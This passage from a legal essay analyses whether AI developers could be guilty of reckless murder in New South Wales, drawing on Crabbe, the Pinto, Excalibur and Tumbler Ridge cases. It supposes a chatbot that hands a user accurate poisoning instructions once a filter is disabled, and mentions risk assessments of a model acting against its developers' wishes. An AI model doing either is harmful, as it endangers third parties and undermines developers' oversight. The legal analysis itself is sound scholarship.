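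Repetition could eventually change that answer. Häggström points out that if every developer accepted a 2 per cent risk of extinction for each new model, extinction would become more likely than not after a few dozen releases (35, if the risks are independent). But each release is a separate decision, often by a different company, and nobody commits murder by adding a small risk to those other people have already taken.

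### "Some person" or the person who died?

The definition that the High Court of Australia adopted in *Crabbe*, from Stephen's *Digest*, supports assessing the probability of death across all users together. It requires the killer to know that the act will probably kill or seriously injure "some person, whether such person is the person actually killed or not". Section 18 of the Crimes Act similarly refers to reckless indifference to "human life", without saying whose.

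The model direction from the Judicial Commission of NSW requires the accused to have realised that the act would probably cause the death of the deceased, whom the judge names. A developer could argue that it had never heard of the deceased and so never thought that person's death was probable.

Applying the jury direction literally to each victim in turn would produce a result that no judge is likely to accept. If a man sets fire to a building where 30 people are asleep, believing that each has a 10 per cent chance of dying, he expects three deaths. The chance that at least one person will die is about 96 per cent, yet he does not think that any particular resident will probably die, so jurors who applied the direction literally could not convict him of murdering anybody. The direction names the deceased because most murder trials concern one victim whom the killer had in view, and judges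 are supposed to adapt it when the facts are different.

Stephen's words do not settle the matter for the prosecution either. They deal with a killer who endangers one person and kills another, such as a poisoner whose intended victim passes the cup to a friend. Nothing in *Crabbe* suggests that the judges were thinking of a tiny risk spread across millions of people in different countries over several years.

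### Two fires

People in New South Wales have committed murder by endangering a group without caring which of its members died. On 18 November 2011, Roger Dean, a nurse at a nursing home in Quakers Hill, in western Sydney, started two fires there. The NSW Coroners Court found that he lit them in beds in two different wings. According to Public Defenders NSW's *Murder Reckless Indifference*, a table of sentences for this kind of murder, he wanted to cover up his theft of painkillers. While the home burned, he retrieved the drug log books and destroyed them, and he did not tell the fire brigade about the second fire.

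Dean pleaded guilty to 11 murders and received a life sentence. It made no difference that he had not chosen those 11 residents. He knew the building and who lived in it. The Otago Daily Times' *Life sentence for nursing home mass murderer* reported that Justice Latham spoke at the sentencing of victims who could not move without help. Because he admitted the murders, no jury had to consider how likely he had thought each death was.

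A jury had to consider three deaths in Rozelle, an inner suburb of Sydney. Adeel Khan owed money and wanted to get out of the lease on his convenience store. In the early hours of 4 September 2014, he tried to burn the store down for a $225,000 insurance payout. SBS's *Khan gets 30 years for fatal explosion* reports that he placed between eight and 12 containers of petrol around the premises, linked them with strips of fabric, and lit the vapour. The explosion killed Chris Noble, who lived above the shop, and Bianka O'Brien and her baby son Jude, who lived in the adjoining unit.

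The jury convicted Khan of murdering Noble but only of manslaughter for the deaths of the O'Briens. SBS's *Khan guilty of manslaughter of mum, baby* gives no reasons for the difference, and juries in Australia do not explain their verdicts. Khan knew all three victims. The Crown alleged that they were regular customers, and SBS's *Sydney shop owner Khan knew victim* reports that he was on friendly terms with them. The jurors may have thought that he expected the fire to kill somebody upstairs but did not expect it to spread next door.

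If that was their reasoning, they considered his foresight victim by victim, as the model direction suggests. Under Stephen's definition, a man who knew that his fire would probably kill Noble would be guilty of murdering anyone else it killed. The split verdict is therefore somewhat encouraging for developers. But it is not a precedent, and it may reflect only the evidence about that building.

In other cases in the Public Defenders NSW table, the killer had not singled out the victim. One man fired ten shots at the window of a brothel and killed somebody in the office. Another fired through the front window of a house after being told it was the wrong house. None of the 19 offenders listed had killed anyone by selling or releasing a product.

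The fires differ from a product release in ways that directly affect foresight. Dean and Khan each created a serious danger in a particular building on a particular night, exposing everyone inside at once. Each could see that someone would probably die without adding up millions of remote risks. No one else's decision came between the fire and the deaths, and neither fire had a legitimate purpose. An executive who approves a chatbot may expect a death just as confidently, but does not know where, when or how it will happen.

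### The bridge-builder and the car-maker

The American legal scholar Kenneth Simons examined this difference most fully in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A driver who goes through a junction knowing he will hit the pedestrian in front of him has individual knowledge, because he knows of a danger to a particular person. A firm that carries out a huge construction project, predicting from experience that some workers will be hurt, has only statistical knowledge. Simons observed that the law generally treats individual knowledge as much more blameworthy, and that this is surprisingly hard to justify.

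A company that builds a long bridge may be almost sure that someone will die building it. A large car-maker can be surer still, since people die in its cars every week. A crane operator who lowers a steel beam onto a colleague he has seen standing below may be less sure that the man will die, yet most people would call the operator a killer and consider the bridge company respectable.

Simons defended the usual view, with qualifications, by questioning whether separate risks should be added together. If each risk was acceptable, a person does not become culpable merely because the risks together made some harm nearly certain. For example, a surgeon who performs 500 necessary operations, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing the patient, has a 99 per cent chance of losing at least one patient. It would be absurd to say that she ought to have stopped after the 68th operation because the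 chance of at least one death passes one half at the 69th.

American civil law makes a similar distinction. People who are substantially certain that they will cause a harm can count as intending it, but the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would limit that rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group of potential victims in a localised area. The drinkers in the motel bar and the residents of the nursing home would fall within this limit, but a billion chatbot users would not.

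The limit is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not explain why the size of the group should matter. Suppose a man puts a weak poison in a city's reservoir, giving each of the city's five million residents a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. He expects about 50 deaths, although no particular resident is likely to die and the group is neither small nor confined to one building. If somebody dies, he is plainly a murderer, and it would be perverse to acquit him because he endangered so many people.

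Simons's argument can accommodate this case, since the poisoner had no good reason to impose even one of those risks. But then, since both the poisoner and the bridge-builder have statistical knowledge, the important difference between them is that only the bridge-builder's risks are justified. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan went further in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They would drop the law's separate categories of intention, knowledge and recklessness and ask only whether people's reasons for acting justified the risks they believed they were imposing.

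A second objection is that giving more weight to knowledge about a particular individual may reflect a bias in how people think about victims. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1968 that the public will send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but will hardly notice if hospitals deteriorate for lack of taxes and a few more people die as a result. The harm is the same whether or not anyone could have identified the victim in advance.

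Even so, knowing that a particular person is in danger usually gives someone a better chance to prevent the death. The crane operator can easily stop the beam. The bridge-builder can prevent every death only by not building the bridge, though it can reduce the number with harnesses and nets. An employee who reads that a user is planning to poison a housemate is in the crane operator's position, while the executives who approved the chatbot are in the bridge-builder's. This is a good reason to treat them differently, but it does not protect a bridge-builder that refuses to buy harnesses.

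### Indiana prosecutes Ford

American prosecutors have tried to convict a manufacturer of homicide over the design of a mass-market product. On 10 August 1978 a van ran into the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto on a highway in northern Indiana. The Pinto caught fire, and the three teenagers inside, sisters Judy and Lyn Ulrich and their cousin Donna, died. A grand jury charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide, for which the maximum penalty was a fine of $30,000.

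Indiana law defined recklessness as a plain, conscious and unjustifiable disregard of harm that "might result", together with a substantial deviation from acceptable standards of conduct, so the prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, did not have to prove that Ford thought death probable. He argued that Ford knew the Pinto's fuel tank, behind the rear axle, could rupture in a rear-end collision, and that the company had rejected inexpensive ways of protecting it.

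Two rulings made his task harder. The relevant statute was newer than the car, so the jury could convict Ford only if it had been reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars in the weeks before the crash, not simply for designing the car badly. The judge also excluded many of Ford's internal documents because they did not concern the 1973 model.

Ford replied that the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars of its time and had met the federal standards that applied to it. Its lawyers said that the van had been travelling at about 50 miles an hour when it hit a stopped car, and that no comparable car would have protected its occupants. Ford had announced a recall in June 1978, and argued that it had been carrying out the recall as fast as it could. The jurors deliberated for four days and acquitted the company in March 1980.

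The acquittal does not rule out a homicide conviction based on statistical knowledge. The judge let the case go to a jury, and the jurors may have blamed the speed of the van or accepted that Ford was hurrying. But the acquittal is a discouraging precedent for prosecutors, who lost under a lower threshold than the one in New South Wales and against a company that had studied the danger.

The most notorious document about the Ford Pinto is a memorandum in which Ford compared the cost of a safety improvement with the value of the lives it would save. Ford prepared the figures for the federal safety regulator. They covered cars and light trucks from the whole American industry, and they concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford estimated that an $11 change to 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100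 vehicles, which it valued at $49.5 million in total. Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that most accounts misdescribe the memorandum's purpose and scope.

Read correctly, the memorandum is a good example of statistical knowledge. It estimated the number of deaths but could not identify any of the victims, and the regulator that received it made the same kind of calculation when deciding which rules to impose. If foreseeing those deaths were enough for murder, manufacturers and officials who rejected a safety rule as too expensive could both face murder charges. A developer's forecast of deaths among its users would look just as damning in court and would need to be read with the same care.

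### The surgeon and the useful product

Under *Crabbe*, a person who expects a death commits murder only if they act "without lawful justification or excuse". Section 18(2) of the Crimes Act also excludes acts for which the accused had "lawful cause or excuse". This exception protects a surgeon who competently performs a necessary operation, even one that will probably kill the patient.

The High Court of Australia said little about how far this exception extends. The judges noted that academic writers consider an act's social purpose or usefulness important in deciding whether it is justifiable, but they did not need to discuss the question, because nothing could have justified driving a truck into a bar. They made clear that the absence of a social purpose is not part of the state of mind for murder. A developer that expected deaths could therefore use its product's benefits only to argue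 that the release was lawful, not to deny having that state of mind.

The developer would need to show that the law accepts this kind of risk in return for this kind of benefit. Showing that selling chatbots is legal would not be enough, because selling rat poison is also legal, and a shopkeeper who deliberately poisons a customer with it has no defence. Acceptance of the risk is easier to show for some products than for others. Regulators approve medicines that they know will kill a few patients. If a medicine causes one fatal reaction per million patients and ten million people take it, it would be expected to kill ten, and nobody suggests that its manufacturer and the officials who approved it are murderers.

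The surgeon's example fits a chatbot much less well. A patient normally agrees to the operation and is meant to benefit from it, whereas the poisoned housemate did not agree to the risk and may never have used the chatbot. Cars are a closer comparison, since they also kill pedestrians who get no benefit from the journey. But governments have openly accepted that risk through licences, design standards and compulsory insurance, and it is less clear that they have accepted the risk from AI models.

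Courts would also find the weighing uncomfortable, because they would have to compare a few deaths with millions of small conveniences and some large benefits, such as earlier medical diagnoses, without an agreed way to measure them. Most judges would probably look for a narrower reason to acquit, such as causation. They would be very reluctant to hold that every large manufacturer of cars, ladders or medicines commits murder when a customer dies, and *Crabbe* leaves them room to avoid that result, although it provides no method for doing so.

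The exception should not cover deaths that the company could easily have avoided. The surgeon in the judges' example was competent, and the operation was necessary. A surgeon who refuses to wash her hands cannot justify the added risk by pointing to the general usefulness of surgery. Similarly, a chatbot's benefits can justify only risks that the company could not remove without losing those benefits.

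Leaving out justified deaths makes little difference unless few avoidable deaths are expected. Suppose a service causes ten deaths a year, and a cheap filter would prevent eight of them without inconveniencing anyone else. The service's usefulness might excuse the other two, but with eight avoidable deaths expected, the chance of at least one is still about 99.97 per cent. For a company whose remaining improvements would prevent only 0.1 deaths a year, that chance would be about 9.5 per cent.

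Even in a case based on the company's knowledge about its users as a whole, the prosecution would also have to prove that the company's wrongdoing caused one particular death. If the missing filter would have prevented eight deaths in ten, there is an 80 per cent chance that it would have saved any given victim. That might satisfy a civil court, but a one-in-five chance that the victim would have died anyway is a reasonable doubt. The Crown would need evidence from the conversation itself, for example that the filter would have blocked the answer the killer followed.

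In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations" and listed strengthening safeguards in long conversations among its tasks. A prosecutor could quote this to show that OpenAI knew about a weakness. It would not show that a remedy was available, and a company that has found a fault may need months to correct it without creating another.

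### What OpenAI's figures measure

The best-known estimates of how many chatbot users are in danger come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

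ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent of them was 1.2 million people, the figure given in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). The same calculation gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI described further work on recognising self-harm and threats to others in May 2026, but it seems not to have published a newer estimate of how many users are affected.

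Given these numbers, OpenAI cannot say that it has never thought about users' deaths. But the numbers count conversations that look worrying, so they do not provide a value of p for the formula. Even that count is uncertain, because OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take a test that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will correctly identify nearly all of the 100 who are ill, but will also flag about 1,000 who are healthy. The company warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because some people will appear in it week after week.

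Most people who plan suicide do not die by it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 3.8 million American adults made a suicide plan in 2022, while about 49,000 people died by suicide, roughly one for every 78 who made a plan. This ratio cannot be applied directly to ChatGPT's users, because OpenAI classified their conversations in a different way.

The World Health Organization's estimates imply that about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, ignoring differences in age and country, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if it had no influence on any of them. Any company with so many customers, including a supermarket chain or a telephone company, knows that some of them will die. But the murder test covers only deaths that the accused's own act causes, and section 18 does not ordinarily cover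 suicide.

It would be equally wrong to combine the prevalence figures with the model's test results. In one evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9 per cent by 1.2 million would give a figure of 108,000 people receiving a bad answer every week, but OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Its definition of a bad answer also includes responses that fall short of its standards without encouraging anyone to die.

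A chatbot can also prevent deaths. Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies how young adults use technology, said in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that even 0.07 per cent can be quite a few people when a service has hundreds of millions of users. He also acknowledged that AI can broaden access to support. Some people who would not call a crisis line may describe their feelings to a chatbot, which may persuade them to seek help. To find the net effect, researchers would have to estimate how many users would have died without the service, and they cannot work that out from the number of worrying conversations.

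If a chatbot contributed to ten deaths in a year and prevented 100, it would reduce deaths by 90. That would be a strong reason for a government to allow it, and it might help the company argue that the release was justified. But the company could still have caused the ten deaths. A doctor who has saved a hundred lives is not allowed to kill a patient, and a company with an excellent overall record could still be responsible for a death that it had been warned about and could easily have prevented.

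## Who in the company must know, and what would prove it?

A company can foresee a death only if the law treats somebody's foresight as the company's. New South Wales legislation probably allows a court to convict a company of murder, but the prosecution would normally have to identify one senior person who expected a death. The employee who read the poisoning conversation is probably too junior for her knowledge to count as the company's, although prosecutors could charge her as an individual. It would also be difficult to prove that expectation from documents, because AI developers' published risk assessments mostly describe disasters as possible or unlikely.

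### Can a company be guilty of murder?

A court cannot imprison a company, and English judges used to say that a company could not commit a crime punishable only by death or imprisonment. Murder carries life imprisonment in New South Wales, but section 16 of the Crimes (Sentencing Procedure) Act 1999 removes this objection because a court may fine a company for an offence otherwise punishable only by imprisonment (NSW Legislation, 2025). The Supreme Court, which tries murder cases, can impose up to 2,000 penalty units of $110 each, or $220,000. The courts already had a similar power under the Crimes Act, according to the explanatory note to the *Crimes (Sentencing Procedure) Bill 1999* (NSW Parliament, 1999).

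Section 16 provides a way to punish a company but does not specify which offences a company can commit. The prosecution would rely on the state's Interpretation Act, under which "person" normally includes a company. It would also point out that Australian courts accept that companies can commit manslaughter, another offence for which individuals go to prison. These are good arguments, but no court seems to have convicted a company of murder in New South Wales, so it remains unsettled whether a company can commit murder there.

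The maximum fine for a company convicted of murder is strangely low. A company convicted of industrial manslaughter, which requires only gross negligence, faces a fine of up to $20 million, about 90 times the limit for murder. Parliament has never set a separate fine for companies that commit murder. NSW Parliament's *Crimes Amendment (Corporate Manslaughter) Bill 2005* (2005) would have created a general offence of corporate manslaughter, with fines of up to $5 million, but it failed. A prosecutor who mainly wanted to punish a large AI developer would therefore have little reason to charge the company with murder. The charge is far more threatening to an individual executive, who could go to prison for life.

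### When the developer is overseas

Most leading AI developers are based outside Australia, but that would not necessarily protect them. Part 1A of the Crimes Act extends the state's criminal law to offences committed partly in New South Wales. Death is an element of murder, so if the housemate dies in Sydney, part of the offence happens there, even if every employee and server is in California. The company's conduct need not also have been a crime in California.

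The position is less clear if the housemate dies on holiday in New Zealand. New South Wales law applies to an offence committed wholly outside the state only if the offence has an effect in the state. The offence must also be a crime where it happened, unless it threatens New South Wales seriously enough to deserve punishment there.

Enforcing the law would be harder than establishing that it applies. Australia could ask the United States to extradite an executive, but it cannot extradite a company. A local subsidiary would be easier to bring to court, but it is a separate legal person, and its sales staff may know nothing about the parent company's safety tests. The police would probably also need help from American authorities to obtain internal documents.

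### Whose mind counts as the company's?

At common law, prosecutors must usually identify a "directing mind", a senior person who can be treated as the company itself, and prove that this person was guilty of the offence. Taylor and Mackenzie's 2013 article on corporate manslaughter, *Staying focused on the big picture*, uses two British disasters to show how much this rule favors large organisations.

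In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. People at every level of P&O European Ferries had been negligent, but the manslaughter case against the company failed because prosecutors could not establish that the directors in charge were at fault. In 1993 four students died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Peter Kite owned and managed the activity centre that had organised the trip, so the court could easily identify him as the company's directing mind. He and the company were both convicted of manslaughter, and he went to prison.

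The Australian common law is similar. The new offence of industrial manslaughter gives prosecutors another possible charge for some deaths, but it does not change who must have foreseen a death in a murder case. If the employee in the chatbot case expected the housemate to die, she would have the state of mind for murder, but the company would not have it merely because she worked there.

Her seniority might matter less if the board had given her complete control over dangerous accounts. In *Meridian Global Funds Management* (1995), a case about a law requiring investors to disclose large shareholdings, the Privy Council in London treated an investment manager's knowledge as his company's. Otherwise the company could have avoided its duty by leaving the purchases to him. A prosecutor could argue that if a developer leaves life-and-death decisions to its head of safety, that person's knowledge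 should count as the developer's. But a court might reasonably hesitate to apply a rule about share disclosures to murder.

### When everyone knows only part of the danger

Suppose a chemist at the company knows that the model's instructions for making a particular poison are accurate and that the dose it recommends is nearly always fatal. A product manager knows the filter for such questions is off. The employee reviewing the conversation knows that the user hates his housemate and has bought the ingredients, but she assumes the recipe is nonsense. A person who knew all these facts would expect a death, but nobody at the company expects one.

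Taylor and Mackenzie note that English common law did not let prosecutors combine several people's conduct to convict a company of manslaughter. The argument against combining several people's knowledge to prove reckless murder is even stronger, because foreseeing a probable death means drawing a conclusion from the facts, and three people who each know only one of the facts have not drawn that conclusion.

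Australian civil courts have been somewhat more flexible. In *Krakowski v Eurolynx Properties* (1995), the High Court said a company could not escape responsibility for a deal just because different officers had handled different parts of it. In *Commonwealth Bank v Kojic* (2016), however, the Federal Court refused to combine what two bank officers knew when neither had reason to think the other's information mattered. These cases suggest a company's duty to share information internally can affect what the law treats it as knowing. A murder charge would still require somebody to have actually foreseen the death.

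Under this rule, a company benefits from having departments that do not talk to each other. A prosecutor would therefore look for the moment when the information came together, such as a meeting where the chemist and the reviewer both spoke, or a summary sent to the chief executive. If the chief executive read the summary and concluded that the housemate would probably die, it would be no defence that several people had contributed to the summary.

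### Could the company's systems reveal what it intended?

The High Court's consumer law case *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) concerned a training college whose students paid their fees with government loans. The college had procedures that helped to identify people whom recruiters had misled or who were unsuited to online study. In 2015 it dropped two of these safeguards, and enrolments rose. The court upheld findings that the college had acted unconscionably and that an executive who knew about the risks had been knowingly involved. Some of the judges drew on academic work on how the systems a company adopts can show its state of mind.

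When the product manager removed the poison filter, the company deliberately gave up a protection, as the college had. A prosecutor could argue from this that the company accepted the extra danger. But the college faced a civil claim about unfair treatment, and the court did not have to find that anyone expected a death. Removing a safeguard usually shows that a company tolerated a higher risk, which is much less than reckless murder requires.

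Federal criminal law already goes beyond the directing mind. *Division 12*, a guide by the Attorney-General's Department to part of the Commonwealth Criminal Code, explains that intention, knowledge and recklessness can all be attributed to a company. A company can be at fault if its board or a senior manager authorised or permitted an offence, if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. If managers routinely told reviewers to ignore threats from paying customers, the prosecution could rely on that practice without proving that any one director had the necessary state of mind.

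These rules do not apply to state crimes such as murder under section 18. They do not apply to all federal crimes either. The ALRC's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020) records that some federal statutes exclude them and use a different model. The Code's provision for adding together the conduct of several employees concerns negligence, so even in a federal case it would not let a court treat three people's partial knowledge as one person's foresight.

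One little-noticed federal offence could still matter to foreign developers. After the 2002 Bali bombings, Parliament enacted section 115.1 of the Code, which makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly cause the death of an Australian citizen or resident through conduct outside Australia. Awareness of a substantial risk can be enough for recklessness under the Code, so the death need not have seemed probable. On a literal reading, the section could apply to executives in California whose decisions kill somebody in Sydney. The federal Attorney-General would have to consent to the prosecution, and *Burns* would still make causation hard to prove if a responsible adult chose to kill. Parliament was plainly thinking of attacks on Australians abroad, so a court might be reluctant to apply the offence to a software company.

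### The yacht that lost its keel

Prosecuting an individual executive avoids the problem of whose mind counts as the company's, but it does not make knowledge or causation easier to prove. The leading New South Wales example is the case of Alex Cittadini, a director and the chief engineer of the Melbourne boatbuilder Applied Alloy Yachts.

The company built a 15-metre racing yacht, *Excalibur*, in 2002. That September, about four months after launch, its keel broke off in the sea north of Sydney. The yacht capsized and four of its six crew died. After the salvage, investigators found that someone had cut through the keel during construction and welded it back together, greatly weakening it. According to Seabreeze's *Boat builder wins Excalibur Manslaughter Appeal* (2009), someone had also polished the metal across the join, which made the cut harder to see.

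Soundings' *Jury in Australia acquits a welder but convicts his boss* reports that the Crown alleged that Cittadini knew about the defective keel or, alternatively, that his quality control was inadequate. His lawyer said the evidence showed he had expressly prohibited the cut. The jury acquitted the welder in charge of the keel, but Sail-World's *Excalibur builder guilty of manslaughter* (2009) reports that it convicted Cittadini on all four counts by a majority verdict.

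Judge Stephen Norrish sentenced Cittadini to three years in prison, with at least 18 months to serve. The judge thought the negligence was serious, but he was not convinced that Cittadini had known about the bad workmanship, and he accepted that Cittadini would have corrected it if he had known. Whoever did the welding might have hidden the bad work from him.

In December 2009 the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the convictions because the verdict was unreasonable, and directed an acquittal. An Australian appeal court can do this if the evidence ought to have left the jurors with a reasonable doubt. If Cittadini did not know about the cut, the Crown had to prove that he was grossly negligent in failing to prevent or discover it, and that his negligence substantially contributed to the deaths. That was difficult, partly because a competent inspection might have missed a concealed cut. The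 Judicial Commission of New South Wales still refers judges to the appeal decision for its summary of the law on causation.

*Cittadini* suggests that an executive is not guilty of homicide merely for running a company whose product kills people. Suppose an engineer at an AI company secretly disables a safety filter and falsifies the test results. If a death follows, prosecutors would struggle to prove manslaughter against the chief executive, even if he or she had supervised the engineer badly. They would have no case for reckless murder, because the chief executive did not expect a death. The result might be different if the engineer had told the chief executive about the disabled filter and the chief executive had ordered the model's release anyway. An acquittal may also come late, as it did for Cittadini, who was cleared more than seven years after the yacht capsized.

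### What would a prosecutor look for?

The prosecution could start with test results from before the model's release. If the model gave accurate poisoning instructions in 40 of 100 attempts, the executives who read that result could hardly deny knowing what it could do. But the prosecution would also need evidence of how likely a real user was to ask the question, follow the answer and kill someone, because the 40 per cent measures only how often the model answered testers.

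Incident logs may supply some of the proof. An executive who reads that three users have already poisoned people with the model's help has a much better reason to expect another death. However, the prosecution would have to prove that the executive read the log, because a system can log an incident without anyone knowing about it. In *Gavalas v Google*, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before his son killed himself, and that the company never restricted the account. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior 2026) discusses the case as a possible basis for a civil duty to protect users. If the allegation is true, it could be strong evidence of negligence, but it would be much weaker evidence that anyone foresaw a probable death unless a person had reviewed the flags and understood them.

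An employee's warning is evidence of what that employee thought, but the accused is more likely to be the manager who received it. Suppose a safety researcher writes, "If we release this, people are going to die." The manager may have considered the researcher an alarmist, or may have believed that a later change had removed the danger. The manager's reply could therefore be more important than the warning. "I know, but we can't miss the launch" is close to a confession, whereas "What would make it safe?" suggests that the manager did not yet expect a death.

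Prosecutors would also compare what people wrote with what they did. If a manager called a risk negligible in a public report but privately told her family not to use the product, that warning would suggest she thought the risk was greater than she had reported. Deleted messages might also be incriminating, but people delete messages for many reasons, and a jury would need some basis for concluding that the manager was hiding an expectation of death rather than just an embarrassing mistake.

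### "Cannot rule out" and "very low"

Published safety reports are easier to obtain than private messages, and developers have often discussed terrible outcomes in them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people trying to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as if it could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, noted that several companies had released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out such help.

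"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence does not exclude something. The phrase can describe a chance of one in a thousand or one in two, so it does not by itself show that anybody thought the event likely. It also concerns what a model can do. Even if a model could definitely help a novice make a weapon, a death would still require somebody to seek that help, get past the safeguards, build the weapon and use it.

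Other reports put the risk lower. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act against its developers' wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and described it as very low but not completely negligible. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If these assessments were sincere, they are evidence against reckless murder, because a very low chance is far from probable. But they do not cover every way the models might cause death. An executive could think a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe while expecting it to help an individual user commit a murder.

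The same language helps prosecutors more when the threshold is lower. A company that publicly says it cannot rule out a serious harm has admitted that the harm is possible, which is the degree of foresight that *Aubrey* requires for reckless injury. The company could still argue that the model's social value justified the risk, and the safeguards it added would support that argument.

Companies also write safety reports for regulators, investors and the public, often with advice from lawyers. A cautious sentence may be a compromise among 20 people that matches none of their exact beliefs. This affects the defence as well as the prosecution, because a chief executive who privately expected deaths could not escape liability by pointing to the words "very low" in a report.

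### Estimates of human extinction

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

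A jury would no doubt remember these shocking numbers. Since courts have refused to draw the line at 50 per cent, a prosecutor might argue that an event with a 25 per cent chance "could well happen". But the murder test concerns the probable result of the accused's own act, while Amodei's estimate concerns the whole future of AI, including the work of his competitors and of governments. His phrase also covers bad outcomes other than mass death.

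Suppose an executive thinks AI has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that cancelling his company's next model would reduce this to 24.5 per cent. By his estimate, releasing the model adds half a percentage point to the risk. That may be a monstrous risk to impose on eight billion people, but he does not foresee that the release will probably kill anyone. He may even believe that his company makes a catastrophe less likely by giving careful people more influence over the technology.

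An estimate above 50 per cent would not automatically prove the case either. A researcher may be convinced that AI will eventually kill everyone while thinking the model she is training today is harmless. Her opinion would be important evidence if she had written that this particular model would probably kill people once released, and it then did.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

The mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 is a closer example of individual knowledge, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the shooter's conversations before the attack. OpenAI disclosed afterward that it had suspended the 18-year-old's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Lior reports that the company did not tell the police because its criteria for doing so required an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

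OpenAI also told the Canadian government that she had opened a second account, which it discovered only after the shooting. If that is right, whatever its staff learned in June 2025 did not include her later use of ChatGPT.

McHugh reported that about a dozen employees had suggested contacting the police, but not how likely each of them thought a killing was. When Lior wrote about the case in April 2026, neither OpenAI nor the authorities had published the exact conversations. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, suggested that OpenAI might have had an opportunity to prevent the attack, but we can only infer whether the police would have stopped the attacker if OpenAI had contacted them.

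A reviewer can sensibly recommend calling the police when the chance of a killing is 5 per cent, because a needless call does far less harm than a massacre. The recommendation therefore shows concern, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer expected a death. Nor does the leaders' decision prove that they thought a killing unlikely. Their test apparently required an immediate risk, and a person can think that someone will probably commit murder within a year without expecting it this week.

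If a similar case arose in New South Wales, a prosecutor would need the messages, the reviewers' notes and a record of what the leaders saw before deciding. Suppose a reviewer thought a massacre was likely, but the leaders had read only a short summary and did not. Under the directing-mind rule, the company would probably lack the state of mind for murder. The reviewer would have that state of mind but could not decide for the company whether to call the police. And because OpenAI suspended the account it knew about, the complaint would mainly concern a failure to warn. Liability for that omission would require a legal duty to act.

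### Choosing not to know

A developer could try to avoid all this evidence by not testing its models, not reading its logs and not employing people to review conversations. Lawyers call it wilful blindness when somebody avoids confirming a fact so that they can later deny knowing it. In some areas of law, a court may treat that person as having known the fact.

In *Crabbe*, the High Court of Australia considered whether the doctrine of wilful blindness could apply to murder. The judges quoted Glanville Williams, who thought that a court should find wilful blindness only when "it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew". In his view, a wilfully blind person already suspects the fact and realises that it is probable. The judges thought this supported the conclusion that the doctrine has no role in murder cases. The Crown does not need the doctrine if the accused realised that death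 was probable, and cannot use it otherwise.

Another academic, Colin Howard, would have gone further. He thought a person who foresaw only a bare possibility of death could be guilty of murder if they then deliberately took no steps to find out how large the risk was. The judges thought this wording was likely to mislead. They required actual knowledge or foresight and said that "imputed knowledge is not enough", though deliberately avoiding an inquiry might be evidence of what the accused really knew.

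Suppose two companies are about to release equally dangerous models. The first runs a test, learns that its model will probably cause a death, and releases it anyway. The second cancels the same test to save money and releases its model without ever thinking a death likely. Only the first company's executives have the state of mind for murder, even though they ran the test. Lior raises a similar concern about civil law, where a broad duty to act on warning signs might encourage AI companies to stop monitoring users, though she expects courts would reject wilful blindness.

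The judges' remark about evidence partly answers the objection. If an executive writes, "Don't run the poison test, because we'll have to stop the launch when we see the results," a jury could infer that he already expected bad results. But the inference depends on why he avoided the test. An executive who cancels it because he thinks there is a one-in-five chance of bad news has behaved badly, but he thought good news more likely. Treating every refusal to test as proof of foresight would in effect bring back the imputed knowledge that *Crabbe* excluded.

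The incentive to avoid testing is also weaker than the comparison suggests, because a company that tests and fixes the fault it finds is in a much better position than one that never tested. Knowledge is legally dangerous mainly to a company that would have gone ahead with the release whatever the tests found, and stopping that release matters more to society than encouraging that company to test. But some danger always remains after the repairs, so a nervous lawyer may still advise executives that keeping fewer records is safer.

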